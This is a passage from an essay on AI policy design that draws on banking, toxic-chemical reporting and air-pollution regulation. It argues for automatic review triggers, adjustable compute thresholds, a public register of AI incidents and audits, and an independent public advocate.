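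Duties that start automatically are harder to neglect, because an official has to break the law to avoid them. SUBSAFE's certificates are an example. American banking shows that the choice of trigger matters. After regulators let insolvent savings institutions stay open in the 1980s, Congress passed a law in 1991 requiring regulators to act whenever a bank's capital fell below set levels. The GAO concluded in 2011 that the requirement had not prevented heavy losses in the financial crisis, partly because capital usually falls only after a bank is already in trouble.

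An AI law should require reviews without waiting for measured harm, for example before each major training run and after a fixed number of months. Triggers can also go out of date. King points out that the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so dangerous models could fall below the threshold if training became more efficient.

Open data lets outsiders keep checking on companies when an agency loses interest. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public register, and the reported amounts fell by nearly half in about a decade. Part of that fall may reflect changes in how companies estimated their releases, since they mostly reported their own figures. A public register of AI incidents, thresholds and audit results would let researchers notice if reports suddenly stopped or every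 audit became favourable.

All these features work better if somebody is ready to defend them. Sabatier (1977), in *Regulatory Policy-Making*, cites research showing that federal air pollution officials adopted an aggressive policy only after they had worked hard to organise public support. A regulator could create an office to represent the public, but its leaders could also close it. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, reports that the PCAOB's board planned to shut its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks. An advocate outside the agency would be harder to remove, especially if the law gave it a share of the industry fee and the right to go to court when the regulator missed a required review.
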